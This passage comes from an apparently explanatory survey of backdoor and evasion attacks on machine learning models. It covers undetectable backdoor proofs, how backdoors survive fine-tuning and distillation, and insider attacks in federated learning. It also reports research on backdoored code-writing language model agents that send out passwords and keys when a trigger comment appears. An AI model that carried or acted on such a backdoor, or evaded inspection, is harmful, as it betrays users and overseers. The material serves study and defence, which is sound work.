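Multiplying the single-row matrix $(0.81,\,-1.3,\,0.6,\,1.1)$ by the vector $z=(1,1,-1,1)$ gives $0.81-1.3-0.6+1.1=0.01$, so adding $z$ to any input hardly changes the matrix's product with that input. Anyone can find $z$ by trying all 16 combinations of signs, but a row with 784 entries, one for each pixel in a small image, has $2^{784}$ combinations, which is too many to try.

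Such vectors also exist for honest matrices. For a fixed $z$, each entry of $Az$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sqrt n$. The chance that it lies within $\kappa\sqrt n$ of zero is about $0.8\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small, and the chance that all $m$ entries do is about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. Since there are $2^n$ possible vectors, the expected number that work is

$$2^n(0.8\kappa)^m,$$

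which exceeds 1 as long as $\kappa$ is more than about $1.25\cdot 2^{-n/m}$. An honest matrix therefore very probably has a suitable $z$, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing $z$ first and then drawing a random matrix that fits it.

Drawing the matrix this way slightly changes its distribution. A matrix with twice as many suitable vectors is twice as likely to come up, because the trainer could have reached it from twice as many starting choices of $z$. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nearly all matrices have about the same number of suitable vectors, so the distortion is small. They measure it by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test can have, however much computing power it uses. The distance between honest and backdoored models is

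$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. This is why they call their backdoor statistically undetectable, whereas the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are only undetectable to efficient tests.

The guarantee is also weaker because the advantage it allows an inspector is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the formula gives about 0.1 if we ignore constants and logarithms, so an inspector who is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model would guess correctly at most 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size. A customer who received a hundred or more such models from one trainer, each with its own key, might be able to combine the weak evidence from all of them.

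### How strong the key is

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of a key by its strength. Let $\delta_0$ be the largest difference in output that remains when the key holder adds $z$ to an input. Let $\delta_1$ be a difference so small that no efficient outsider, even one with all the weights, can find two inputs whose outputs are that close. The strength is $\delta_1/\delta_0$, and the key is worth something only if this is more than 1. They prove that the strength is at least about

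$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the numerator is about $10^{30}$ and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 1,000, so the strength is about $10^{27}$ divided by $\beta$.

The later layers can remove much of this guaranteed strength. They may use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. With the common setting of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100.

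In small experiments on a single layer, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key and let several algorithms search for a vector that did as well as the key. The table shows the length of $Az$ for the planted key and for the best vectors that three of the algorithms found.

| Columns $n$ | Rows $m$ | Planted key | Best vector found without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $1.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.03 |
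| 100 | 20 | $2.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.09 |
| 100 | 30 | $3.3\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.13 |

The key did about 200 to 400 million times better than the searches. But the proof of undetectability does not apply to these matrices, because their keys make $Az$ too small. With $n=100$ and $m=10$, a matrix with no planted key would almost certainly have no vector that makes $Az$ anywhere near as small as $10^{-10}$, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could recognise the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but they have not proved this. The planted product also can't be arbitrarily small, because the standard lattice algorithm LLL would then recover the key.

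They also trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer of 256 rows and 784 columns. At this size the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because the distance formula gives about 0.57 and the strength formula gives about 0.02 even before the division by $\beta$. A simple classifier placed on top of the network recognised about 89% of the pictures, which shows that a network under the three constraints can learn a useful task. It does not show that the backdoor is both strong and hidden.

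This kind of key would be of limited use to the dishonest loan firm. It cannot turn a refusal into an approval, because $x$ and $x+z$ get nearly the same output. At most, an applicant who would be approved could change every field of the application and keep the approval. The theorem also does not cover yes-or-no classifiers, because they give the same answer to so many inputs that anyone can find two such inputs without a key.

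The key is more dangerous in a system that compares outputs. For example, a website might turn every uploaded picture into a list of numbers and block any whose numbers closely match those of a banned picture. The key holder could add a large multiple of $z$ to a banned picture, and the system would still block the result even if it looked harmless. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a trainer reveals $z$ to prove that it made the model, since nobody else could have found such a vector.

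### Hiding a sparse secret in a trained network

All of these white-box constructions need a layer of random weights that training does not change, but in most networks training changes all the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from an honestly trained image classifier.

They change only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. If $w$ holds the incoming weights of one unit, the trainer replaces it with

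$$\tilde w=w+\eta+\xi s.$$

Here $s$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, $\xi$ is a random number that sets how far the weights move along $s$, and $\eta$ is random noise in all directions. A faint pattern added to an image produces a signal along $s$, which the altered weights carry from layer to layer until it reaches the attacker's chosen class. The noise serves only to hide the change along $s$, and finding that change in the noise amounts to solving the sparse PCA problem.

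Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the pattern succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. Accuracy on clean images was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower than before the attack. Three published detectors were right 56% of the time on average (an advantage of 0.12).

The weak point of the proof is that Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with one that has weights $w+\eta$, the honest weights plus the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a backdoored model with an honestly trained one. Choudhary and colleagues say explicitly that their reference network need not resemble what any training procedure produces. Their theorem therefore shows only that an inspector can't tell noise with a backdoor from noise without one. An inspector might still be able to tell a tampered network from an honestly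 trained one, which has no added noise.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter. They prove that, under a condition on how confidently the original network classifies, the noisy network gives the same answer as the original on every input. A detector that never flags a clean network would therefore have to pass the noisy one, and then also the backdoored one. This is a good argument against a detector whose only task is to decide whether a backdoor is present. But a bank has no reason to accept every clean network. If honest contractors don't add noise to finished weights, the bank can reject any network that seems to contain it and will rarely reject an honest contractor's work.

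The accuracy loss of up to 8.5 points is another difficulty, whether the backdoor or the noise caused it. If the noisy reference gives exactly the same answers as the original network, it is equally accurate, so the loss must come from the backdoor. An inspector who knew the original accuracy could then use an ordinary accuracy test to help tell the backdoored network from the reference. If the noise caused the loss, the reference does not give the same answers as the original. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become very wide. The loss may disappear there, but the networks in the experiments were not wide enough.

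### The assumptions behind the proofs

The constructions depend on different assumptions, so a discovery that undermines one of them may leave the others intact.

| Construction | Inspector sees | Models covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | answers only | any classifier | one-way functions exist |
| Cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | whole model | one hidden layer of random cosine features | lattice problems are hard |
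| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | whole model | one hidden layer of random ReLU units | planted clique is hard |
| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | whole model | deep networks under the three constraints | none for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for strength |
| Sparse secret (Choudhary and colleagues) | whole model | trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | sparse PCA is hard, which follows from planted clique |

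The most important limitation in practice is that the proofs cover only certain models. If a bank orders an ordinary network, in which training adjusts every layer, none of the proofs for random layers applies to it. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept for this reason. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and others that covers a wider class of networks, including language models. It uses program obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can understand how it works. The construction is far too slow to use, and even honestly trained models would have to contain scrambled programs. Ordinary networks may still have hidden backdoors, but nobody has proved that they can contain undetectable ones.

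The sparse PCA constructions assume that the planted clique problem is hard. In a network of 10,000 points where a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, the largest group in which every point is linked to every other will have about 21 members. The problem is to tell whether someone has secretly picked a larger group, say 50 points, and linked them all to each other. Choudhary and colleagues report that researchers widely believe this to be infeasible when the secret group has fewer than $\sqrt n$ members, where $n$ is the number of points, so fewer than 100 here.

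The evidence for this belief is mainly that nobody has found an efficient method. The problem's difficulty also has a known upper limit, because an inspector could check every group of 22 points for one that is fully linked, which would rarely arise by chance. This example has about $10^{67}$ groups of that size, too many to check, but in general the work grows only like $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is faster than any fixed power of $n$ and much slower than exponential growth.

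The assumption that lattice problems are hard has stronger support than the same assumption about planted clique. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues use the problems of estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector and finding a set of short vectors that point in independent directions. They assume that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both problems for all lattices. This requires only that some lattices be hard for one of the two problems, and it implies that CLWE is hard even on randomly drawn examples. Planted clique has no comparable proof linking its hardest cases to random ones.

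### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack works on structured lattices, which several new encryption standards use. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that these lattices have algebraic properties that make encryption faster. The attack exploits those properties. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each component.

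The backdoor proofs rely on lattices in general. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthen the case that cryptography based on them is secure. CIRG does not discuss backdoors, but the November attack does not seem to refute the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues or of Bogdanov and colleagues. Those assumptions need only some lattices to be hard, so even a complete break of structured lattices would not refute them.

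CIRG also mentions separate attacks that need no quantum computer but again apply only to structured lattices. They run slightly faster than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve.

The results could matter for the signature backdoor if the trainer chose a signature scheme based on structured lattices, but the danger is remote for now. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of two current standards, one of which is a signature scheme. Ryan notes that the attack is useful only when the structured components are far larger than those in the standards. The trainer could also switch to another scheme, since any one-way function is enough to build signatures.

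If someone found an efficient algorithm for all lattices, the cosine backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability, and an inspector might be able to find the layers. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain exactly as hard to detect, because that part of their proof assumes nothing about lattices. But the proof would no longer guarantee that outsiders can't find inputs with nearly identical outputs, so the key might give the trainer no advantage over them.

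## Attacks at training time and after deployment compared

In both evasion and backdoor attacks, the bank receives altered applications. A dishonest trainer who is passive can therefore be treated as an ordinary evasion attacker with better information, but an active one can also create weaknesses that honest training would not have produced.

### Three dates

The phrase "training-time attack" conflates when the attacker gains access, when it changes the model (if it ever does), and when the harm occurs.

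| Attacker | Gains access | Changes the model | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with queries | after deployment | never | on submitting an altered input |
| Outsider with published weights | on publication | never | on submitting an altered input |
| Passive trainer | during training | never | on submitting an altered input |
| Active trainer | during training | during training | on submitting an altered input, or from the first day if ordinary inputs are enough |

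A passive trainer gains access during training but, like any evasion attacker, attacks after deployment. The early access still matters because the bank can block a customer who sends suspicious queries but cannot take back what the firm has already seen.

Only an active trainer leaves evidence in the model for an inspector to find. A passive trainer delivers exactly the model an honest firm would have delivered, so no inspection before launch can expose the trainer.

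The order of moves also matters. Goodfellow argues that a defender who moves second usually wins, because it can train the model on the attacks it has seen, but that defending first against an attacker who then adapts is extremely difficult. The bank moves first against every evasion attacker, while an active trainer moves both before and after the bank. It plants the weakness before the bank tests the model, then chooses which applications to alter afterward.

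### Four attackers compared

| | Outsider with queries | Outsider with published weights | Passive trainer that kept the weights | Active trainer with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can exploit the weakness | anyone who finds it | anyone who finds it | anyone who finds it | holders of the key |
| Size of the change | often well above the boundary distance | close to the boundary distance | close to the boundary distance | chosen by the trainer |
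| Queries before the attack | from a few to thousands | none | none | none |
| What the bank can notice | queries, altered input | altered input | altered input | altered input, sometimes traces in the data or model |
| Repair | harden the model | harden the model | harden the model | train again from clean materials |

A passive trainer that kept the weights is in the same position as an outsider with published weights, except that the trainer has them even if the bank never publishes them.

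Natural weaknesses are harder to remove by retraining than planted ones. If the bank trains a new model from clean records, with its own code and random numbers, the backdoor is gone, but the new model will still have adversarial examples because honest training produces them too. Hardening a model against them usually makes it less accurate for honest customers. Goodfellow calculated in 2018 that for one hardened ImageNet network, this loss of accuracy was worth accepting only if at least about 7.1% of the images it received were adversarial. The share of altered applications a bank receives is probably much smaller.

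Goldwasser and colleagues stress that anyone may find and use a natural adversarial example, whereas using a planted one requires a secret key. They also compare the size of the change needed, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ with the key and about $\sqrt d$ for natural examples, but this comparison is less reliable.

### How large a change each attack needs

The figure of $\sqrt d$ comes from geometry. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs made up of $d$ yes-or-no fields, with every combination equally likely. Suppose the model errs on 1% of these inputs. The attacker has to change enough fields to turn a typical input into one that the model gets wrong.

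The number of yeses in a random input averages $d/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt d/2$. The attacker's task is hardest when the errors lie as close together as possible, for example when they are the 1% of inputs with the fewest yeses. Those inputs are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average. An applicant with an average number of yeses therefore has to change about

$$2.33\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{2}\approx 1.16\sqrt d$$

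of them to no. With 10,000 fields, that is 116 changes, or just over 1% of the form. Any other arrangement of the errors makes the task no harder. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for large $d$, fewer than $1.17\sqrt d$ changes are enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, and twice as many raise it to 99%.

The figure of $d^{\varepsilon}$ comes from cryptography. In the cosine backdoor, how hard the key is to find depends on $s$, the number of entries it changes. The trainer takes a hard problem with $s$ entries, scatters them over random positions in a longer vector, and fills the other $d-s$ positions with ordinary random numbers. The backdoor is undetectable if every test fails, counting only tests whose running time is a fixed power of $d$. If $s=d^{\varepsilon}$, a fixed power of $d$ is also a fixed power of $s$, so the proof works for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The key has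 length $2\sqrt s$.

This comparison favours the key only when inputs are very large. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, the key changes ten entries, but a problem with ten entries is probably far too small to be hard in practice. If a secure key needed 500 entries, it would change fewer entries than the geometric bound only when the input had more than about 180,000 entries.

The comparison also depends on the measure of size. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers inputs whose entries all lie between 0 and 1, which together form a cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate its theorem for the $L_2$ measure. If the model assigns less than half of the cube to a class, an input from that class is either misclassified already or within distance $r$ of an adversarial example,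 with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. With $U=100$ and $r=1.5$, the probability is 99.1%, no matter how many entries the input has. The key's length grows with $d$, so in this measure and under these assumptions, natural adversarial examples need the smaller change. For the $L_\infty$ measure, the theorem gives no useful guarantee when $d$ is large.

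Real data may not meet the assumptions of either theorem. Diochnos and colleagues say their bounds do not cover images or speech. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced photographs to several resolutions and found that the part of the cube each class fills shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. $U$ then grows so fast that the formula gives no guarantee. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct at higher resolution, and the researchers leave open whether geometry or the networks' design explains this.

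Size is therefore an unreliable way to tell planted weaknesses from natural ones. The secret key is a better way, as long as nobody can attack equally well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues pointed out that the cosine backdoor does not meet this condition.

### What survives further training

The bank may later train its model further on new loans (fine-tuning), retrain it from fresh random weights, or switch to a different architecture. An evasion attacker plants nothing in the model, so these steps have nothing to remove. If the attacker can see the new weights, it computes a new attack. Otherwise, it uses the old model as a surrogate for the new one.

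The outcome for an active trainer depends on which part of the process it changed. The table covers the case where the bank does the later training honestly but reuses the firm's records.

| What the trainer changed | Fine-tuning | Fresh weights | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | often weakens the backdoor | backdoor returns | backdoor probably returns |
| Random numbers in a fixed layer | backdoor stays if the layer stays fixed | removes it | removes it |
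| Finished weights | results vary | removes it | removes it |
| Architecture | backdoor stays | backdoor stays | removes it |

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared three of these attacks. Their own attack adds a connection from the input image to a late layer of the network. When the image contains a small checkerboard of black and white pixels, the connection adds a value large enough to swamp the network's other signals. Otherwise, it carries almost nothing. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer results, because the attacker does not know what weights the customer will train.

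When researchers fine-tuned a network for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, a backdoor planted by poisoning faded slowly, and one made by editing the weights disappeared after a single pass through the data. An architectural backdoor, triggered by a checkerboard pattern, still worked. The researchers then retrained the networks from fresh weights on clean pictures of faces. Only the architectural backdoor remained, and the checkerboard cut accuracy to chance. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the malicious route is part of the network's structure, which retraining doesn't change.

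Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor can survive any amount of gradient descent. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a slight change in that weight would alter the loss. The signature check outputs zero for every input without a valid signature, and none of the bank's records has one. A slight change to a weight inside the check leaves the output at zero on those records, so the gradient is zero and the weight never changes.

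They also show how to freeze a whole network. The trainer builds three identical copies of it from units that output 0 or 1, then adds a final unit that takes a majority vote by checking whether the three outputs add up to more than 1.5. Changing one weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two still decide the majority. Slightly changing the 1.5 threshold has no effect either, because the sum is always 0 or 3. Training therefore leaves the network unchanged, since every gradient is zero.

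A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network would quickly notice that none of its weights changed. The signature check avoids this problem because the rest of the network trains normally. But the proof covers only gradient descent, and replacing the weights with new random ones would destroy the check. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their cosine and ReLU backdoors can survive gradient descent on the random layer.

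Recent experiments on language models show that an attacker can design a backdoor to withstand later training that the attacker does not control. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models that write and run code. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the model sent a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker's server. The researchers then trained the models as an honest developer would, first by fine-tuning on successful examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks.

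A short calculation shows when fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Let $L_b$ be the loss on the backdoor task, which is low when the backdoor works, and $L_c$ the loss on the developer's clean data. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights $w$ to $w-\eta\nabla L_c$, and the backdoor loss becomes approximately

$$L_b(w)-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c.$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and erodes it if they point in opposite directions. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained the backdoored models further before release, without the developer's data, to lower $L_b$ and bring the gradients closer together. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in 100 tests per model. The unprepared backdoor had worked every time before the developer's training.

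| Model size (parameters) | Unprepared: after fine-tuning | Unprepared: after reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning | Prepared: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors the most, and reinforcement learning barely affected what was left. Even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can place the comment in many files.

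Steps that preserve a model's accuracy can also preserve its backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a similarly designed trigger still worked 67% of the time after a small language model had learned new tasks. The model was then only 81% accurate on its original task, judging film reviews. Mixing clean film reviews into the new training data raised its accuracy to 88%, but also the trigger's success rate to 100%.

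### Whether a robust model would be enough

If a backdoor is just a way to make adversarial examples, a bank that defends itself against evasion may not need a separate defence against its trainer. The argument has four premises:

1. The trainer can do harm only through altered inputs that someone submits after deployment.
2. Each of these inputs differs only slightly from one that the model handles correctly.
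3. No slight alteration changes the answer of a robust model.
4. The bank can obtain a robust model, or verify that it has one, without trusting the trainer.

The argument works well against a passive trainer, which can attack only with altered inputs, but less well against an active one. An active trainer can flip the labels on one district's records, which can harm honest applicants without anyone altering an application. A perfectly robust model can still be wrong about those applicants, because robustness only means that small changes to an input don't change the model's answer.

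Triggers also do not have to be small. The sticker on the stop sign was easy to see, and the trigger in the one-sample attack on CIFAR-10 was about four times as long as the largest real image. An attacker only needs the bank to accept the altered application as genuine, and the bank may accept a large change in a field it never checks. Goodfellow calls the usual contest over small changes a "toy game", useful for basic research but a poor model of most real attacks. This argument does not apply to the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because its key makes a large change that leaves the output almost the same.

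The third premise is true by definition, but no useful loan model can be robust on every possible input. A model that approves some applications and refuses others has a decision boundary, and a small change to an input next to that boundary can always flip the decision. At most, the bank can ask that few real applicants lie near the boundary.

The fourth premise conflicts with the existence of undetectable backdoors. Suppose honest training always produced a robust model, and the bank had an efficient test that passed every robust model and failed every model with adversarial examples near its inputs. The test would distinguish honestly trained models from backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability. Any efficient test must therefore pass some backdoored models or fail some honestly trained ones.

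How much this rules out depends on what the bank can see. If the bank can only query the model, the signature backdoor is enough, because it hides an adversarial example near every input. If the bank can read the weights, the trainer would need an undetectable backdoor for a training method that otherwise produces robust models. The cosine method does not qualify, because its models are not robust even without a backdoor.

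The bank could also make the model robust itself by averaging the model's scores over many copies of each input, each with random noise added, as Goldwasser and colleagues propose. Two similar applications produce almost the same set of noisy copies, so their averages are close, whatever the trainer did to the model. This protects only against changes that are small compared with the noise. A trainer that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. The bank could add more noise, but that would make the model less accurate. A bank that doesn't trust the trainer therefore also needs another way to spot larger changes.

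### Published, fine-tuned and copied models

Publishing the weights removes the passive trainer's advantage in evasion, but not necessarily an active trainer's. For example, outsiders who have the weights still can't use the signature backdoor.

A trainer that poisoned the model has less protection from competing attackers. Abad and colleagues ran an ordinary evasion attack on poisoned networks, using the weights but not the trigger, to make the networks predict the backdoor's target class. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the original triggers worked on 87% to 100% of images, depending on the type of trigger. The ordinary attack worked on 11% to 92% of images when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range, and on 69% to 98% when the limit was four times as large. An outsider who can make larger changes therefore needs the trigger much less.

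A trainer may also leave before the last round of fine-tuning. A passive trainer's copy of the weights then no longer matches the final model exactly, but it is probably a good surrogate because it shares that model's architecture and earlier training. An active trainer can even use the customer's fine-tuning to switch on a backdoor.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for image networks in *Poison-then-Hide*. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a network on data similar to the customer's, and searches for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the network. Finally, the attacker trains the network to ignore the trigger, but only enough that the attacker's class scores slightly below another class. The customer's clean fine-tuning undoes this last step.

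In one test, the attacker prepared the network with one collection of aerial images and the customer fine-tuned it on another. The trigger then made the network classify 87% of images from other classes as "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best earlier attack of this kind. The gap was much smaller, 72% against 63%, on tissue images from a hospital whose data the customer had not used. The attacker has to guess the customer's task and at least one of its classes. If the guess is right, the network responds normally to the trigger when tested on delivery, so the customer would have to test it again after fine-tuning.

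The bank might also hire another contractor to copy the model into a smaller one through distillation, which trains the copy to imitate the original's answers on clean data. The copy has its own weights and often a different architecture. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that four ordinary backdoors worked on more than 96% of ImageNet pictures in the original networks and on less than 1% in the copies. The clean pictures did not contain the triggers, so the copies were never trained on the original networks' responses to them.

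Lee and colleagues then designed a backdoor that distillation does pass on. They searched for a pattern that many training pictures already nearly contained, such as a certain kind of patch in the bottom right corner. They gave the attacker's label to the 3% to 5% of pictures that came closest to the pattern. During distillation, the old network gives the attacker's answer on clean pictures that happen to contain the pattern, and the new network learns to do the same. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by pasting the pattern into a picture.

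This backdoor worked on 95% to 99% of pictures in the copies. It made the original networks 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate, partly because some unaltered pictures set it off. It also passed to copies trained on different photographs and on computer-generated images, but it failed completely when the contractor used 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the attacker's. A contractor could also keep the backdoor out of the new model by training it on the true outcomes of past loans instead of the old model's answers, provided the dishonest firm did not supply the labels.

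## Trainers and participants in collaborative learning

In the loan example, one firm held all the records and ran all the training. Suppose instead that 100 banks want to build a loan model together, but privacy law stops them from sharing customer records. They can use collaborative learning, in which several parties train one model without openly pooling their data. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the main arrangements. The parties can send their results to a central server or exchange them directly with their neighbours in a network.

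In federated learning, the clients, here the banks, train on their own data, and a server usually averages their model updates. The banks and the server each run part of the training, so all 101 are trainers, but each has less access and control than the firm had.

### One round of federated training

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe a round as follows:

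1. The server picks $m$ of the $n$ clients at random and sends them the current global model $G^t$.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, which gives a local model $L_i^{t+1}$.
3. Each client sends back the difference $L_i^{t+1}-G^t$, called its update.
4. The server combines the updates into the next global model:

$$G^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right).$$

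The server sets the rate $\eta$. If $\eta=n/m$, the new global model is the plain average of the local models. With 100 banks and $\eta=1$, each update moves the global model by a hundredth of the update's length.

Many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones.

| | Client | Server | Server with secure aggregation |
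|---|---|---|---|
| Sees training inputs | its own | none directly | none directly |
| Sees updates | its own | each client's | only the sum |
| Sees the global model | when the server picks it | always | always |
| Can change | its data, its training, its update | which clients take part, the averaging, the model it sends out | the same |

The server may still learn something about the inputs. If a bank trains a logistic loan model for one step on a single application $x$, the weights change in proportion to $(p-y)x$ and the constant $b$ changes in proportion to $p-y$, where $p$ is the model's probability of refusal and $y$ is the label. The server can divide the first change by the second to recover the whole application. This division doesn't work on real updates, which combine many records and many steps, but Guo and colleagues report that other researchers reconstructed training samples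 from updates with an optimisation method.

This gives a passive server little help with evasion, because the server already has the weights. A passive client's gain depends on whether it can read the model it receives.

### Passive clients that can read the model

If every bank receives the finished model, a dishonest employee at any of them can prepare a white-box evasion attack and have a borrower use it at another bank.

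Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much better such an insider does than an outsider. They divided each of three datasets among 40 clients, giving each client a different mix of data. The datasets were CIFAR-10, photographs of celebrities' faces, and news articles that the model had to classify as real or fake. Each client then attacked all the others. The outsider attacked with a surrogate model, trained separately by the same federated method but with a different random seed.

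They also tried adversarial training as a defence. Each client used its own copy of the model to make adversarial examples, then added them to its training data with the correct labels. The table shows how often the clients' models were right. "Hardened" means with adversarial training.

| Data | Model | No attack | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93% | 0% | 2% |
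| CIFAR-10 | hardened | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | hardened and personalised | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Faces | ordinary | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| Faces | hardened | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| Faces | hardened and personalised | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| News | ordinary | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| News | hardened | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| News | hardened and personalised | 79% | 52% | 53% |

Without a defence, an insider had almost no advantage over an outsider on CIFAR-10, because the outsider's surrogate was already good enough to attack the model. Adversarial training stopped most of the outsider's attacks but far fewer of the insider's. An insider can compute the hardened model's remaining weaknesses from its weights, while an outsider has only a surrogate.

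Personalisation takes away some of the insider's advantage, because the insider no longer has exactly the model it is attacking. Kim and colleagues had the clients train three shared models, which each client combined in its own proportions. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under insider attack from 30% to 48%, but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 66%. Clients that trained alone, without adversarial training, classified 33% of images correctly under insider attack, but only 38% without an attack.

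### Passive clients that keep only their data

Some systems try to stop clients from reading the model. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, give the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns from its users' typing. They argue that a user would have to break into the app or decrypt its messages to get the model. A client in such a system can still behave honestly during training and then train a surrogate model on its own data.

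In a test of this attack, the CIFAR-10 training images were divided evenly among 100 clients, 500 each. The target was a ResNet50, a large image network, whose training was stopped at 90% accuracy. The attacker pooled the images of some of the clients, trained a surrogate on them centrally, and could change each pixel of an image by up to 8/255 of its range. The transfer rate is the share of altered images fooling the surrogate that also fooled the target, counting only images that both networks classified correctly before they were altered.

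| Share of clients whose data the attacker had | How the attacker trained the surrogate | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 2% | ordinary training | about 3% |
| 1% | with pretraining and varied images | 36% |
| 2% | with pretraining and varied images | 48% |
| 7% to 10% | with pretraining and varied images | over 80% |
| 20% | ordinary training | 90% |
| 100% | ordinary training | 72% |
| 100% | federated training | 99% |

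A single client's images were almost useless by themselves. Starting with a network pretrained on ImageNet and training on automatically varied copies of the images raised the figure from about 3% to 36%. An outsider could also use both techniques. A stronger attack, AutoAttack, reached more than 80% with data from only three clients.

The attacker with all the participants' data did worse than the one with a fifth of it. Li and colleagues suggest that once the surrogate is accurate enough, the main remaining difference is that only the target was trained with federated learning. When the attacker simulated federated training on its own computer, the transfer rate kept rising with more data.

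They also tested whether the attacker needed the actual training images. A surrogate trained on images from the same distribution that were not used in the federated training was less effective, and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, was ineffective. Li and colleagues conclude that the data a client gains by taking part is crucial to the attack. But Richards and colleagues found that attacks tended to be slightly less effective when the surrogate shared more of the target's CIFAR-10 images, so the advantage may depend on how the two models are trained.

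Li and colleagues also conclude that federated models resist transferred attacks better than centrally trained ones. The transfer rates for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 support this only if the attacker trains its surrogate model centrally.

| Surrogate | Against a federated target | Against a central target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained centrally | 72% | 91% |
| Trained by federated learning | 99.8% | 98% |

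The same pattern held for a smaller network and for a set of ImageNet photographs. A client knows it took part in federated learning, so it can choose the better kind of surrogate. It does not need to know how the data were divided, because surrogates trained on a different random division worked about as well.

Attacks made with centrally trained surrogates transferred less well when more clients shared the data, when the clients' data differed more, and when the server averaged more updates per round. A server can therefore make such attacks somewhat harder by picking more clients each round.

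### Clients with similar customers

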